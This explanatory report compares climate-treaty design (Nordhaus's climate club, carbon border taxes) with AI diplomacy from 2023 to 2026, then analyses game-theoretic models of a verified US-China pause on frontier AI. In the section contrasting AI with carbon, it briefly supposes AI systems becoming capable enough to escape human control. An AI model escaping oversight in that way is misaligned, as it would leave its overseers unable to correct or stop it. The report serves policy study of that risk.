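| | Cost of cutting emissions | Climate damage avoided | Effect of tariffs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tariff, US joins | −11.9 | 10.7 | 0 | −1.2 |
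| No tariff, US stays out | −0.3 | 7.3 | 0 | 7.0 |
| 4% tariff, US joins | −11.9 | 10.7 | 36.7 | 35.5 |
| 4% tariff, US stays out | −0.3 | 7.3 | −15.6 | −8.6 |

The United States is $8.2 billion better off outside the club if there is no tariff, and $44.1 billion better off inside if the tariff is 4 per cent. Most of that change is the $36.7 billion it would gain from its own tariffs on countries still outside, and that gain disappears when everyone has joined. But the $15.6 billion it would lose as an outsider would be enough on its own to outweigh the $8.2 billion.

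A country can gain from its own tariff if it buys so much that foreign sellers lower their prices to keep the business. This works only for small tariffs, and only if the other side doesn't respond with its own tariffs. Nordhaus assumed that governments would amend trade law to allow the climate club's tariff and forbid retaliation.

He then divided the world into 15 regions and tested 44 combinations of carbon price and tariff. He looked for groups that were stable in a stricter sense than Barrett's, meaning that no set of regions could gain by changing sides together.

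| Carbon price per ton | Emissions cut if all join | Effect of the tariff |
|---|---|---|
| $12.50 | 9% | All join at about 2% |
| $25 | 18% | All join at about 2% |
| $50 | 36% | The club gets over 90% of the possible gain from about 5% |
| $100 | 72% | Some stay out even at 10% |

In Nordhaus's model, no region joined the climate club at any carbon price when there was no tariff. He also started the model from the group of countries that had accepted caps under Kyoto, and without penalties that group broke up every time. When he assumed identical countries, he calculated groups about as small as Barrett's.

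The club fails at a carbon price of $100 a ton because the cost of joining rises much faster than the penalty for staying out. In Nordhaus's simple model, the cost of cutting emissions rises with the square of the cut. Quadrupling the carbon price quadruples the cut and raises its cost about 16 times, while a 4 per cent tariff hurts an outsider no more than before. The penalty is about the right size at a mid-range price. With a price of $25 a ton and a 2 per cent tariff, the United States would lose $10 billion a year by staying out alone, and its extra emissions would do $16 billion of damage to other countries.

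Regions would not agree on the carbon price. When Nordhaus assumed that a ton of carbon dioxide does $25 of damage worldwide, the price that suited South Africa best was $9 and China's was $14, against $28 for the United States and $38 for the European Union. Countries whose industries burn a lot of fuel for what they produce, such as South Africa, could end up worse off than if there were no club.

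The Montreal Protocol dealt with such differences through payments, but Nordhaus left them out of his club, apart from suggesting that the poorest countries might not have to join. He worried that countries would never stop arguing over how to divide the gains. If three regions divide a gain of 300 equally, two of them can agree to take 110 each and leave the third with 80, and two regions can overturn any new division in the same way. Montreal's fund gave countries less to argue over because it paid only for the extra costs of complying. Even so, the OECD found that each tightening of the treaty had become a financial negotiation.

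### A border tax compared with a club

A tax on the carbon in imports requires less of other governments than a climate club, because they don't have to join anything. *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?* (Farrokhi and Lashkaripour, 2025) estimates the most that each approach could achieve. Its model covers 18 industries in 13 countries, the European Union and five other regions, using mostly 2014 data, and tracks energy through international supply chains.

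If every government set the border taxes that suited it best, world emissions would fall by only a further 1.3 per cent, which is 3.4 per cent of what an ideal worldwide carbon price would achieve. In the model, the effect is small for three reasons. The tax is based on the average emissions of a whole industry in a country, so a single factory gains nothing by becoming cleaner. It leaves out goods that never cross a border, which account for a large share of emissions. It also lowers the world price of fossil fuel, so countries without a carbon tax burn more.

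The climate club did far better. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour looked for the highest carbon price at which every country would still join. If the European Union and the United States start the club, that price is $53 a ton, and world emissions fall by 18.6 per cent. If China starts it with them, the price rises to $89 and emissions fall by 28 per cent, about 68 per cent of the ideal cut. If the European Union starts it alone, the club achieves about a third of the ideal cut.

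These results partly answer the objection that Nordhaus ruled out retaliation. Outsiders in the newer model can put their own trade taxes on members, yet everyone still joins, so nobody has to pay a penalty. However, the model assumes that the founders keep to the club's rules, and the best result requires the European Union, the United States and China all to be founders. Getting those three to commit is a large part of the problem the club is supposed to solve.

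The European Union has chosen a border tax, the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism. From October 2023, importers of steel, aluminium, cement, fertiliser, hydrogen and electricity had to report the emissions from making these goods. Since January 2026 they have been liable for a charge tied to the EU carbon price. Importers can subtract a carbon price that the producer has already paid at home, which gives foreign governments a reason to tax carbon themselves and keep the revenue. They can also use a factory's own emissions data, which deals with part of the problem of industry averages. But under a 2025 amendment, importers buy their first certificates in February 2027, so trade figures up to late 2026 can show how companies reacted to the reporting rules and the prospect of paying, but not to actual payments.

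### When a trade penalty works

A trade penalty works only if an outsider would rather comply than lose the trade. In Nordhaus's 40 cases with a tariff, Canada joined 88 per cent of the time, the European Union 83 per cent, China 63 per cent, India 53 per cent and South Africa 45 per cent. Countries that trade a lot and emit little relative to their output were the most likely to join. A country that can make the restricted product itself and sell it at home is hard to persuade with trade restrictions alone, which is why India and China could hold out for money before agreeing to give up CFCs. Penalties also work better when a larger group imposes them, because the outsider has fewer other places to sell.

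Members also have to gain from the penalty or lose little by it, or they will not keep it up. Nordhaus cites European sanctions on Russian energy companies as a penalty that fails this test, because they would probably raise Europe's own energy prices. Montreal's members lost little by refusing CFCs from outsiders because they were giving up CFCs anyway. Small tariffs can even leave a large importer better off. But outsiders have to believe that members will impose the penalty. Barrett doubted this for climate change, arguing that trade restrictions strong enough to work might be neither credible nor legitimate. He preferred separate but linked agreements on individual gases.

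Finally, customs officers have to be able to recognise the goods they are supposed to stop. They could test the contents of a cylinder or a refrigerator for CFCs, but they couldn't tell whether a factory had used CFCs to clean a circuit board. A uniform tariff avoids this problem because officers only need to know which country the goods came from. But it charges clean and dirty producers alike, and it departs from ordinary trade law, which Nordhaus therefore wanted to amend. Some proposed AI treaties copy Montreal's rules against non-members, and customs officers enforcing them would likewise be unable to tell whether a product had been made with AI.

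## The AI summits and the US-China talks: governments that want different things

Governments have not yet agreed on what a treaty about AI would be for, whereas those that negotiated the Montreal Protocol all wanted to protect the ozone layer and argued mostly about who should pay. Between 2023 and 2026, governments held four AI summits and started a dialogue at the United Nations, and the United States and China opened bilateral talks, but none of these has limited the development of frontier AI.

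### Four summits and a UN dialogue

Britain held the first AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 to discuss the dangers of frontier AI. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration. They accepted that the most capable models could cause serious and even catastrophic harm, and agreed to study the risks together. That agreement led to the *International AI Safety Report*.

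In Seoul in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on risk thresholds, the points at which a model would be too dangerous without safeguards. China attended but did not sign. The firmest promise came from 16 companies, including China's Zhipu AI. Each said it would not develop or release a model if it could not keep severe risks below limits the company would set itself.

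The Paris summit of February 2025 paid more attention to jobs, energy use and access to AI. About 60 countries, including China and India, signed its statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. The British government said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little on national security. The United States had objected to Kyoto because other countries escaped its rules, but in Paris it objected to the rules themselves.

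In February 2026, India announced that 88 countries and international organisations, including the United States, China and Britain, had endorsed the New Delhi summit's declaration on spreading the benefits of AI. At the summit, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. The US endorsement did not contradict his statement, because the declaration obliged nobody to do anything. Barrett suspected that environmental treaties with many members also require little of them.

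The United States has also opposed the UN's work on AI governance. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and scheduled the dialogue's first session for Geneva in July 2026. The dialogue covers only non-military uses of AI and cannot make binding rules. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegate said the panel went beyond the UN's mandate.

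### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

American and Chinese officials had met once to discuss AI, in Geneva in May 2024, and issued no joint statement. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons.

Talks resumed under President Donald Trump. After he visited Beijing in May 2026, the Chinese foreign ministry announced that he and Xi had agreed to hold government talks on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). Officials held the first round in September as part of their regular trade negotiations, according to the Chinese commerce ministry (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

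During Xi's state visit to Washington later that month, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. China's summary, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), lists both commitments as the seventh of eight items and calls the talks an AI dialogue. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), has the same commitments but calls the talks a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", after the term Trump prefers to AI.

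Trump and Xi met again for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. The week before, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who manages the American side of the relationship, had said the dialogue would share testing methods and create a direct alert channel for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions neither measure. It says that Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control, and that the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole.

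The next day, Bessent told CNBC the main result, which was that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. Bessent also described it in two ways. His first version covered "any military decisions". His second, which The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* also quotes, was that no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved. The second version would let an AI system choose targets on its own once a person had approved the operation. Without an agreed text, neither government can hold the other to the stricter version.

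### What each government says it wants

An executive order Trump signed in January 2025 made it American policy to sustain and enhance the country's global dominance in AI. Bessent's reason for this is defensive. *Trump, Xi did not discuss Nvidia's Huang* (The Korea Times, 2026) quotes him calling American AI companies "our shield" against foreign AI and reports him saying they must keep their lead through innovation, the best chips and smart policy. Trump also cares about the money. He told Fox News in November that he would accept reasonable regulation, but not if it destroyed "trillions of dollars of value" (Frudd, *Bessent*, 2026).

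China's government wants growth, technological self-reliance and a larger say in the rules. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023, it said that every country has an equal right to develop and use AI, and it opposed exclusive groups that hold others back. This was clearly aimed at American export controls. A government plan of August 2025 aims for more than 90 per cent adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2030. The 2023 initiative also calls for AI to stay under human control, as Xi has done at both of his autumn meetings with Trump.

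The EU has done more than any other government to put safety into law. Its AI Act of 2024 aims to protect health, safety and fundamental rights while encouraging the use of AI across the single market. It puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. The European Commission also wants Europe to become a leader in AI, and its *AI Continent Action Plan* of April 2025 promised large investments in computing power.

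Poorer and middle-sized states mostly ask for a share of AI's benefits. In July 2024 more than 140 countries co-sponsored a Chinese resolution in the UN General Assembly on helping developing countries build their AI capacity. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) identifies the same priority in national policies, many of which aim at access to compute, skills, models that work in local languages and a domestic AI industry. According to the paper, many of these governments find the benefits of AI a more pressing concern than its risks.

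### Would any of them hold back if the others did?

Whether a government would hold back depends on which of the three payoff tables applies. In an assurance game, it would hold back once it was sure its rival would too. In a prisoner's dilemma, it would also need the threat of a penalty. A government with different goals would refuse even if it fully trusted its rival.

Vance's position came closest to the assurance game. In May 2025 Ross Douthat of *The New York Times* asked him whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause as well. Reliable inspections would address that worry.

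They would not address the reasons Trump gave in the autumn of 2026. After Xi's visit to Washington, he said that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes", that it led China by at least a year, and that it did not want to open up its technology, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. In Shenzhen he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". He told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety rules, but his stated objections to going further were that regulation would destroy value and lose the United States its lead. He did not object that China would cheat. He also said after Shenzhen that "whoever wins SI wins". A government that believes this expects a very large prize for coming first, and in the RAND model of Abraham and colleagues, a large prize turns an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma.

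The two governments also differ on how dangerous AI is. According to CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi's tone has been more measured. The contrast persisted in Shenzhen, where Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Benton's (2026) *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*.

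Despite Xi's tone, neither official Chinese account of the autumn meetings contains a proposal to slow Chinese development in return for American restraint. If Trump is right about the American lead, a freeze would lock it in, so China has a reason not to propose one. China might want something in exchange, such as better access to chips, but three days before the Shenzhen meeting the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips.

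The EU did not make its rules depend on what others did, but this is weak evidence that it is more cooperative than the other large economies. By Schwab and colleagues' definition, it has no frontier developer of its own. They put Mistral, the leading French company, below the frontier on estimated training compute. Slower frontier development would thus mainly hurt American and Chinese companies, and the EU might be less willing to regulate if it led the race.

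Most other states have no frontier development to restrain. They would benefit if the leading countries slowed down safely, and would lose if the slowdown delayed the tools they are waiting for. They are hardly free-riders in the way that countries outside the Kyoto Protocol were, because those countries had emissions they could have cut.

The table for different goals best fits the American and Chinese statements on a general slowdown. Human control of weapons looks more like an assurance game, because neither government has said that it wants machines to start a war on their own. These conclusions rest on public statements, and governments have reasons to hide their real preferences. A leader might deny being willing to accept a pause in order to get better terms, or praise cooperation while intending to cheat.

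The tables also treat each country as a single player with fixed goals. After the Shenzhen meeting, the Democratic congresswoman Yassamin Ansari called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Her party gained ground in the midterm elections that month. If her view spread in Congress, American payoffs could change even if nothing changed in China.

### Disagreement about standards

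AI standards give another way to tell disagreement from free-riding. Nora von Ingersleben-Seip's *Competition and cooperation in artificial intelligence standard setting* (2023) found that technical experts from rival countries, including the United States and China, readily work together on technical standards, while governments are much less willing to agree on ethical ones. She attributes the difference to who takes part, what the standard is about and which strategic game the participants are playing.

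With a technical standard, such as a common format or test method, each participant gains by using the same one as the rest. An ethical standard governs what a government may do to its own citizens, or what a company may do to its users. A government that rejects one usually wants a different standard, and it doesn't get a free benefit when other countries adopt the one it dislikes. Von Ingersleben-Seip called her empirical analysis preliminary, and it predates most of the rules on frontier models. It also covers standards rather than a pause, and two governments with opposite views on surveillance could still both fear losing control of an AI system.

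Experts still work together more easily than governments do. Researchers from Renmin University of China and the University of Cambridge led *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report by the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, with contributors from Alibaba, Huawei and the British Standards Institution. It proposes comparable safety tests, shared ways to check that developers keep their commitments, and joint reporting of incidents. It leaves out military uses and states that it represents no country's position. Of the 24 countries it reviewed, fewer than 30 per cent had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. Washington and Beijing now propose to exchange such reports.

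Schwab and colleagues reviewed the laws and official guidance on AI that the EU and 19 countries other than the United States and China had adopted by 30 July 2026. They sorted the provisions into four areas: assessing systemic risks, testing models, banning certain uses, and reporting serious incidents. Sixteen of the 20 governments had provisions in at least three areas, but only 22 per cent of all provisions were in binding law. Outside the EU, no government legally requires model developers to have their models evaluated. Prohibitions address uses of AI systems nearly four times as often as their capabilities, so authorities can usually act only after someone has misused a system.

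A free-riding government would choose weak rules and leave Brussels or Washington to police developers. But Schwab and colleagues explain the weak rules differently, saying that these governments can neither license nor tax the foreign companies they are dealing with. Their study mapped what the rules contain, so it cannot show why governments wrote them that way. Kenya and Nigeria are slight evidence against free-riding, since both are drafting some of the most demanding duties on AI providers in the sample and neither had an obvious need to go first. However, a draft commits a government to little until it becomes law.

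Many poorer states are also asked to accept rules they had no part in writing. The Council of Europe opened a treaty on AI, human rights and democracy for signature in 2024. Schwab and colleagues count eleven non-member states that negotiated it, five of them Latin American and the rest rich. None were from Africa, South Asia or Southeast Asia. Governments in those regions that stay out of the treaty may simply be declining a text that reflects other countries' priorities.

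### Hopeless rivalry, a stag hunt or an excuse

Some analysts think that rivalry rules out serious cooperation for now. A Chatham House study that Schwab and colleagues summarise argues that coordination will remain blocked while private companies hold the data on what models can do, great powers refuse binding commitments and institutions cannot enforce anything. It predicts that this will change only after an AI crisis that crosses borders. Events in 2026 partly support this view. Disputes over AI chips and export controls continued through the Shenzhen meeting, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. But the two governments also agreed on an incident channel without such a crisis. The channel requires little of either government, but it could still matter in an emergency, when each side has to judge quickly whether an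 attack by an AI system was deliberate.

Others see a stag hunt, which is another name for the assurance game. In the story, hunters can catch a stag only if all of them keep their posts, but each is tempted to leave and catch a hare alone. Katzke and Futerman's case for cooperation on superintelligence has this structure, since they argue that the race endangers the racers themselves. The best evidence for it in the governments' own words is Vance's answer about pausing and the shared language on human control. But the American president does not appear to think racing is very dangerous. He called the technology "almost completely good" in Shenzhen, and a government that sees little danger in racing will see little to gain from joint restraint, however much it trusts its rival. Evidence about the danger may therefore do more for cooperation than inspections would.

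Finally, the race may be an excuse to avoid regulation. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who also co-led the World Internet Conference report, warned in 2018 that talk of an AI race could itself push developers to neglect safety, whether or not a race existed. Governments and companies that dislike regulation for other reasons can use such talk, since a foreign rival makes almost any domestic rule look like a concession. Trump's remark about trillions of dollars supports this reading, because that cost would be the same if China had no AI industry. Bessent's cyberattack argument is harder to dismiss, since attacks that use foreign models would be a real reason to want strong defences, but it is not a reason why American developers could not also accept safety tests before they release a model.

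## A US-China pause on frontier AI, as modelled

Neither Washington nor Beijing has offered to halt frontier AI development, but researchers have described how a joint halt might work. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) is a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the group, which calls the scenario Plan A because it is a recommendation rather than a prediction. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the aim is to spread development over about a decade instead of a single year.

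The economist Li Gan's working paper *Agreements Have a Clock* (November 2026) summarises the plan and tries to test it. In Gan's summary, the two countries agree in 2029 not to race, pause frontier development in 2035 at the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. Each side declares its compute, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and developers train models only in audited clusters and let outsiders see their research. The pause is deliberately temporary. *A short summary of AI 2040* explains that a permanent pause would almost certainly fall apart within years or decades, and that the risk of someone secretly building superintelligence grows with every year a pause lasts.

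### How AI differs from carbon emissions

In Barrett's climate model, no more than three countries cooperate, but a pause on frontier AI could begin with two. With the same costs and benefits as in the ten-country example, each of the two earns 2 if both cooperate fully and 1.5 if neither does. A country that openly left would gain nothing, because the other would cut its effort too and both would earn 1.5. But a country that cheated while the other kept its promise would earn 2.5. Two countries can therefore sustain an agreement if each notices cheating soon enough to respond.

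A pause by the US and China alone may not be enough for long. A long halt would give other countries time to catch up, and Roussel and colleagues expect a pause to become harder to sustain with more players. Plan A recommends a deal between "all major world powers".

Countries would give up more by holding back on AI than they do under climate policy. Abraham and colleagues cite estimates that AI could be worth $17 trillion to $26 trillion a year worldwide, and military power is also at stake. Kokotajlo replies that nobody will enjoy the growth unless the danger is avoided. "We're not exactly de-growthers," he told Semafor. A pause on the most capable models would still let countries use existing AI more widely, so they would give up only part of the gain.

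AI risk makes cooperation easier than climate change does. Nearly all the damage from a country's coal burning falls on the rest of the world, but a country that loses control of a very capable AI system harms its own people along with everyone else. Even a government that cares only about its own citizens therefore has a strong reason to be careful. This is less true of misuse, whose victims may live far from the developer.

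AI safety is nonetheless a global public good, meaning that every country benefits whether or not it contributes, and one country's benefit leaves no less for the others. Restraint requires a large sacrifice, so it invites free-riding. Safety research requires less, because other countries can easily copy published knowledge. A country may even gain by sharing its research with a rival, because the rival's accidents could harm both. A single careless AI project could undo everyone else's precautions, whereas one country's carbon cuts still help if another country does nothing.

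The danger from AI may rise sharply once systems become capable enough to escape control, whereas each tonne of carbon dioxide does a little more damage. In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments, a threshold helped students cooperate only when they knew roughly where it was, and nobody knows where it is for AI. Gan assumes that the danger rises steeply but without a sudden jump, with three quarters of it coming in the upper half of his capability scale. Developers working at full speed would cross that half in the last three months of an eighteen-month period.

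A breach is also harder to undo. A country that exceeds its emissions limit for a year adds a little to a large stock, and other countries can respond before much harm follows. If a country used a pause to build a decisive AI system, others might have no chance to respond. A failed agreement could even be worse than no agreement. *Plan A by AI 2040* argues that a race after a failed deal would be much faster and more dangerous, especially if a shortage of computing power would otherwise have held development back.

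Cheating is probably also harder to detect than it is under a climate agreement, where governments can estimate a country's carbon emissions from the fuel it burns. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) argues that countries could verify rules for AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One scheme would put special-purpose hardware in data centres and set up a data centre that both sides have checked, where they could run tests without revealing private data. Limits on AI inside weapons and other mobile devices face much greater political obstacles.

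Inspectors would need other methods to verify limits on research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how they could do this, taking into account that researchers need compute to test ideas, that few people can advance the frontier, and that AI will probably automate much of the work. Inspectors could monitor compute and the few experts, but automation could make monitoring experts ineffective because a secret project would need fewer people.

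Governments would also have to agree on what counts as a breach, and banned AI research is harder to define than a tonne of carbon dioxide. In the Plan A scenario, a Chinese company gets promising results in 2031 on continual learning, which would let a model learn on the job. The technique could be worth a great deal, but it would undermine pre-release safety checks. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan contains no procedure for settling such disputes.

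### When a pause serves each country's own interest

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published the founding model of an AI race in 2016. In it, teams skimp on safety to win, and disaster becomes more likely when rivals know too much about each other's progress. Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager extended the work to rival states in 2024, examining how the risk depends on the decisiveness of the race and on uncertainty about capabilities. In both models the players choose how careful to be.

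Roussel and colleagues model two states that each choose between pausing and racing. A state that wins without losing control scores 1, and its rival scores 1 − *W*, where *W* is the size of the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1. If the winner loses control, both score −*C*. The winner has a 15 per cent chance of losing control if it raced and none if it paused. Racing against a rival that pauses raises a state's chance of winning, and raises it more when there is less uncertainty about what superintelligence requires. Somebody still builds superintelligence after a joint pause, so the pause is closer to slow, careful development than to a ban.

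Suppose that the two states are equal, the winner takes everything (*W* = 1) and uncertainty is low. A state whose rival pauses should pause too if

*C* ≥ (1/0.15) × 0.78 × 0.5 − 1 ≈ 1.6

Here 0.15 is the risk from racing, 0.78 reflects the speed gained by racing, and 0.5 is the state's chance of losing a fair contest. Joint restraint is therefore stable if each government thinks losing control is at least 1.6 times as bad as winning safely is good. The paper's other formulas give the following ranges of *C*.

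| Situation | Both race | Only the leader pauses | Both race or both pause | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal states, winner takes all | Below 1.6 | – | 1.6 to 8.9 | Above 8.9 |
| Same, with more uncertainty | Below 0.8 | – | 0.8 to 2.2 | Above 2.2 |
| Equal states, *W* = 0.7 | Below 0.8 | – | 0.8 to 5.9 | Above 5.9 |
| One state well ahead, winner takes all | Below 1.4 | 1.4 to 3.6 | – | Above 3.6 |

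The fourth column is an assurance game. In the last row, the leader would win 88 per cent of the time if both states behaved alike. That lead makes the leader more willing to pause, but the state behind will pause only if it fears loss of control more than twice as much as it would need to if the two were level. If the United States is as far ahead as Trump says, China is harder to persuade than the United States.

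These thresholds are not very high for a government that thinks superintelligence could end human life, but it is uncertain whether governments think so. Roussel and colleagues argue that they are moving towards this view, citing open letters, opinion polls, the Bletchley summit and the new government safety institutes. Most of that evidence dates from 2023 and 2024, and Trump's remarks in the autumn of 2026 suggest otherwise.

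The 15 per cent figure is a judgement based on surveys in which between 38 and 51 per cent of AI researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. Two of its authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, though anyone can check the algebra.

### How long cheating can stay hidden

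In the RAND model of Abraham and colleagues, with the same prizes as before (10 for the first country to reach AGI and 2 for the second), a country gains 1.6 by racing against a slower rival. If the danger from racing lowers each country's payoff by 1, countries that choose only once face a prisoner's dilemma.

When the countries choose repeatedly, AGI arrives in each round with probability *q*. If it doesn't, both countries collect that round's ordinary returns from AI and choose again. Suppose each promises to go slowly as long as the other does, and to race for ever once the other has raced. A country that cheats gets a one-round head start worth 1.6*q*, but it also takes on the danger of racing, which counts as a loss of 1 because the race will then last until AGI arrives. If ordinary returns are the same whether the countries race or go slowly, neither cheats as long as *q* is below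 0.625.

That result depends on the rival noticing the cheating after a single round. If cheating stays hidden for *n* rounds, the head start is worth 1.6 × [1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ]. With a 10 per cent chance of AGI in each round (*q* = 0.1), restraint holds if cheating stays hidden for nine rounds, but not if it stays hidden for ten. Abraham and colleagues likewise conclude that threats of punishment work only if countries can detect cheating.

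Ordinary returns can make restraint easier or harder to sustain. In a simpler version of the model, the countries commit to one course until AGI arrives, so neither can punish the other for cheating. Going slowly together must then yield a higher return per round than racing alone. With the same numbers, the difference has to be at least 0.07 when *q* is 0.1 and 0.6 when *q* is 0.5, so restraint gets harder to sustain as AGI gets closer. The model keeps *q* fixed, but in reality the chance may rise as knowledge accumulates.

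They also assume that both governments hold the same beliefs about the danger, and that the danger is the same whether one country races or both do. A government that discovers cheating can therefore join the race without increasing the danger. If two racing countries are more dangerous than one, that government might prefer to stay paused, in which case its threat to race would not deter cheating.

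### Gan's model of a pause that runs out of time

Gan begins with a leader that stops alone while a follower six months behind keeps going. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of techniques from the leader. As the gap closes, there is less left to copy and the follower slows down. If its own research ran at a constant speed, the time it needed to catch up would exceed its original lag by a factor of

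(1 + *u*) × ln(1 + *u*) / *u*

where *u* is the ratio of diffusion to its own research when the leader stops. When *u* is 3.9 the factor is 2, so a follower six months behind needs 12 months.

Gan took the six- and 12-month inputs from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), where they are judgements in a worked example. Gan also took from it the assumption that, at full speed, developers would need 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that beats top human experts in every field, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe on the way. Gan fitted the rest of the model to these figures.

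In a joint pause, both countries stop improving their AI and continue safety research. Each government then scores the outcomes like this.

| | Follower pauses | Follower advances secretly |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses | Both 2.5 | Leader 0.6, follower 3.2 |
| Leader advances secretly | Leader 3.2, follower 0.6 | Both 1.0 |

The scores come from assumed values. Survival is worth 1 to each government and strategic control is worth 4, which they split equally unless one of them breaks out alone. The chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if neither advances, 20 per cent if one does and 40 per cent if both do. Developing AI lowers a government's score by 0.8 and pausing lowers it by 0.2. A joint pause therefore gives each government a score of 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5. Without inspections, the model is a prisoner's dilemma.

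If a country cheats and inspectors find out in time, the other country restarts and both get the race score of 1.0. If they don't, the cheater gets 3.2. A country that keeps the agreement gets 2.5, so cheating has no expected advantage if the chance of being caught in time is at least 0.7/2.2, or about 32 per cent. When the follower needs 12 months to catch up, inspectors have 12 months to find the cheating, so inspections that would take 31 months on average to expose a cheater are enough to deter cheating. In the example, inspections lower each country's score by 0.86, less than the 1.5 that each gains by pausing instead of racing, so both would sign.

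The pause gets harder to enforce the longer it lasts, because chips keep accumulating. Both countries' AI stands still, but their compute doubles every six months, and a follower that starts cheating later can use all of it. It then catches up faster, which leaves inspectors less time to detect the cheating, so each country has to pay for more inspections.

| Month of the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Inspection cost to each country | Gain from pausing |
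|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.5 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.5 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 1.5 |

In the model, enough inspection to deter cheating costs more than the gain from the pause after month 18.9, when the follower needs 6.9 months to catch up. Such inspection is still possible after that, but neither country would agree to pay for it. The leader's visible lead has not shrunk by then. The time limit comes entirely from the growth of compute, so an agreement that also stopped both countries from adding chips would remove it.

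Even before month 18.9, mutual racing remains stable too, so the inspections make a pause possible without ensuring that anyone starts one.

### What moves the date

Gan says that the numbers describe a scenario and do not estimate any country's abilities, and that the values placed on survival and control are not based on evidence. The dates shift a good deal when the inputs change.

| Change to the example | Last month at which the pause can hold |
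|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Inspections cost half as much | 31.8 |
| Inspections cost twice as much | Never holds |
| Verified, equal safety research by both | 25.5 |
| A government needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Leader would get 55 per cent of control in an open race | 10.8 |
| Follower has as much compute as the leader | Never holds |
| Full-speed development takes 36 months instead of 18 | 19.1 |

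The cost of inspections has the largest effect on the result. If that cost is halved, cooperation lasts until month 31.8 of the planned 36-month pause. By then the scheduled restart would come before a cheater could catch up, so the game no longer applies. This gives governments a reason to develop inspection methods before they need them. Harack and colleagues think that early research could reduce both the cost and the security worries, and the American think tank IFP wants Washington to use its AI dialogue with Beijing to prepare verification measures.

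The cost of 27 per unit of inspection is invented, and Gan counts only resource costs. The model leaves out false alarms and the security risk of being inspected, which Coe and Vaynman consider the main obstacle to arms control. Inspections that only make cheating unprofitable would still miss about two in three cheaters, so a more cautious government would want better odds. To catch at least half within the first 12 months, each country would have to spend 1.56 on inspection from the start, already more than the 1.5 it gains.

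Equal safety research extends the agreement because it makes pausing more attractive without making cheating more attractive. In Gan's simulation, it cuts the risk left after a 36-month pause by about a third. In the game, a cut of that size lowers the risk under a joint pause from 10 to 6.8 per cent and raises the score for pausing from 2.5 to 2.6. Countries will then pay for more inspection and have less to gain from cheating. The benefit holds as long as checking the safety work raises inspection costs by no more than 27 per cent.

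The example's follower is also weak on its own. Diffusion provides 81 per cent of its progress at the start, and its own research equals what the leader could do with 1.7 per cent of its compute. If diffusion provided 61 per cent, the pause could hold only until month 8, and at 41 per cent only until month 2.5. How long a pause with China could last therefore depends heavily on how much of China's progress comes from copying American techniques, which Gan inferred from the assumed catch-up time rather than measured. A follower with as much compute as the leader, but still six months behind, would catch up in 4.4 months. Such countries could start an agreement only if inspections were cheaper.

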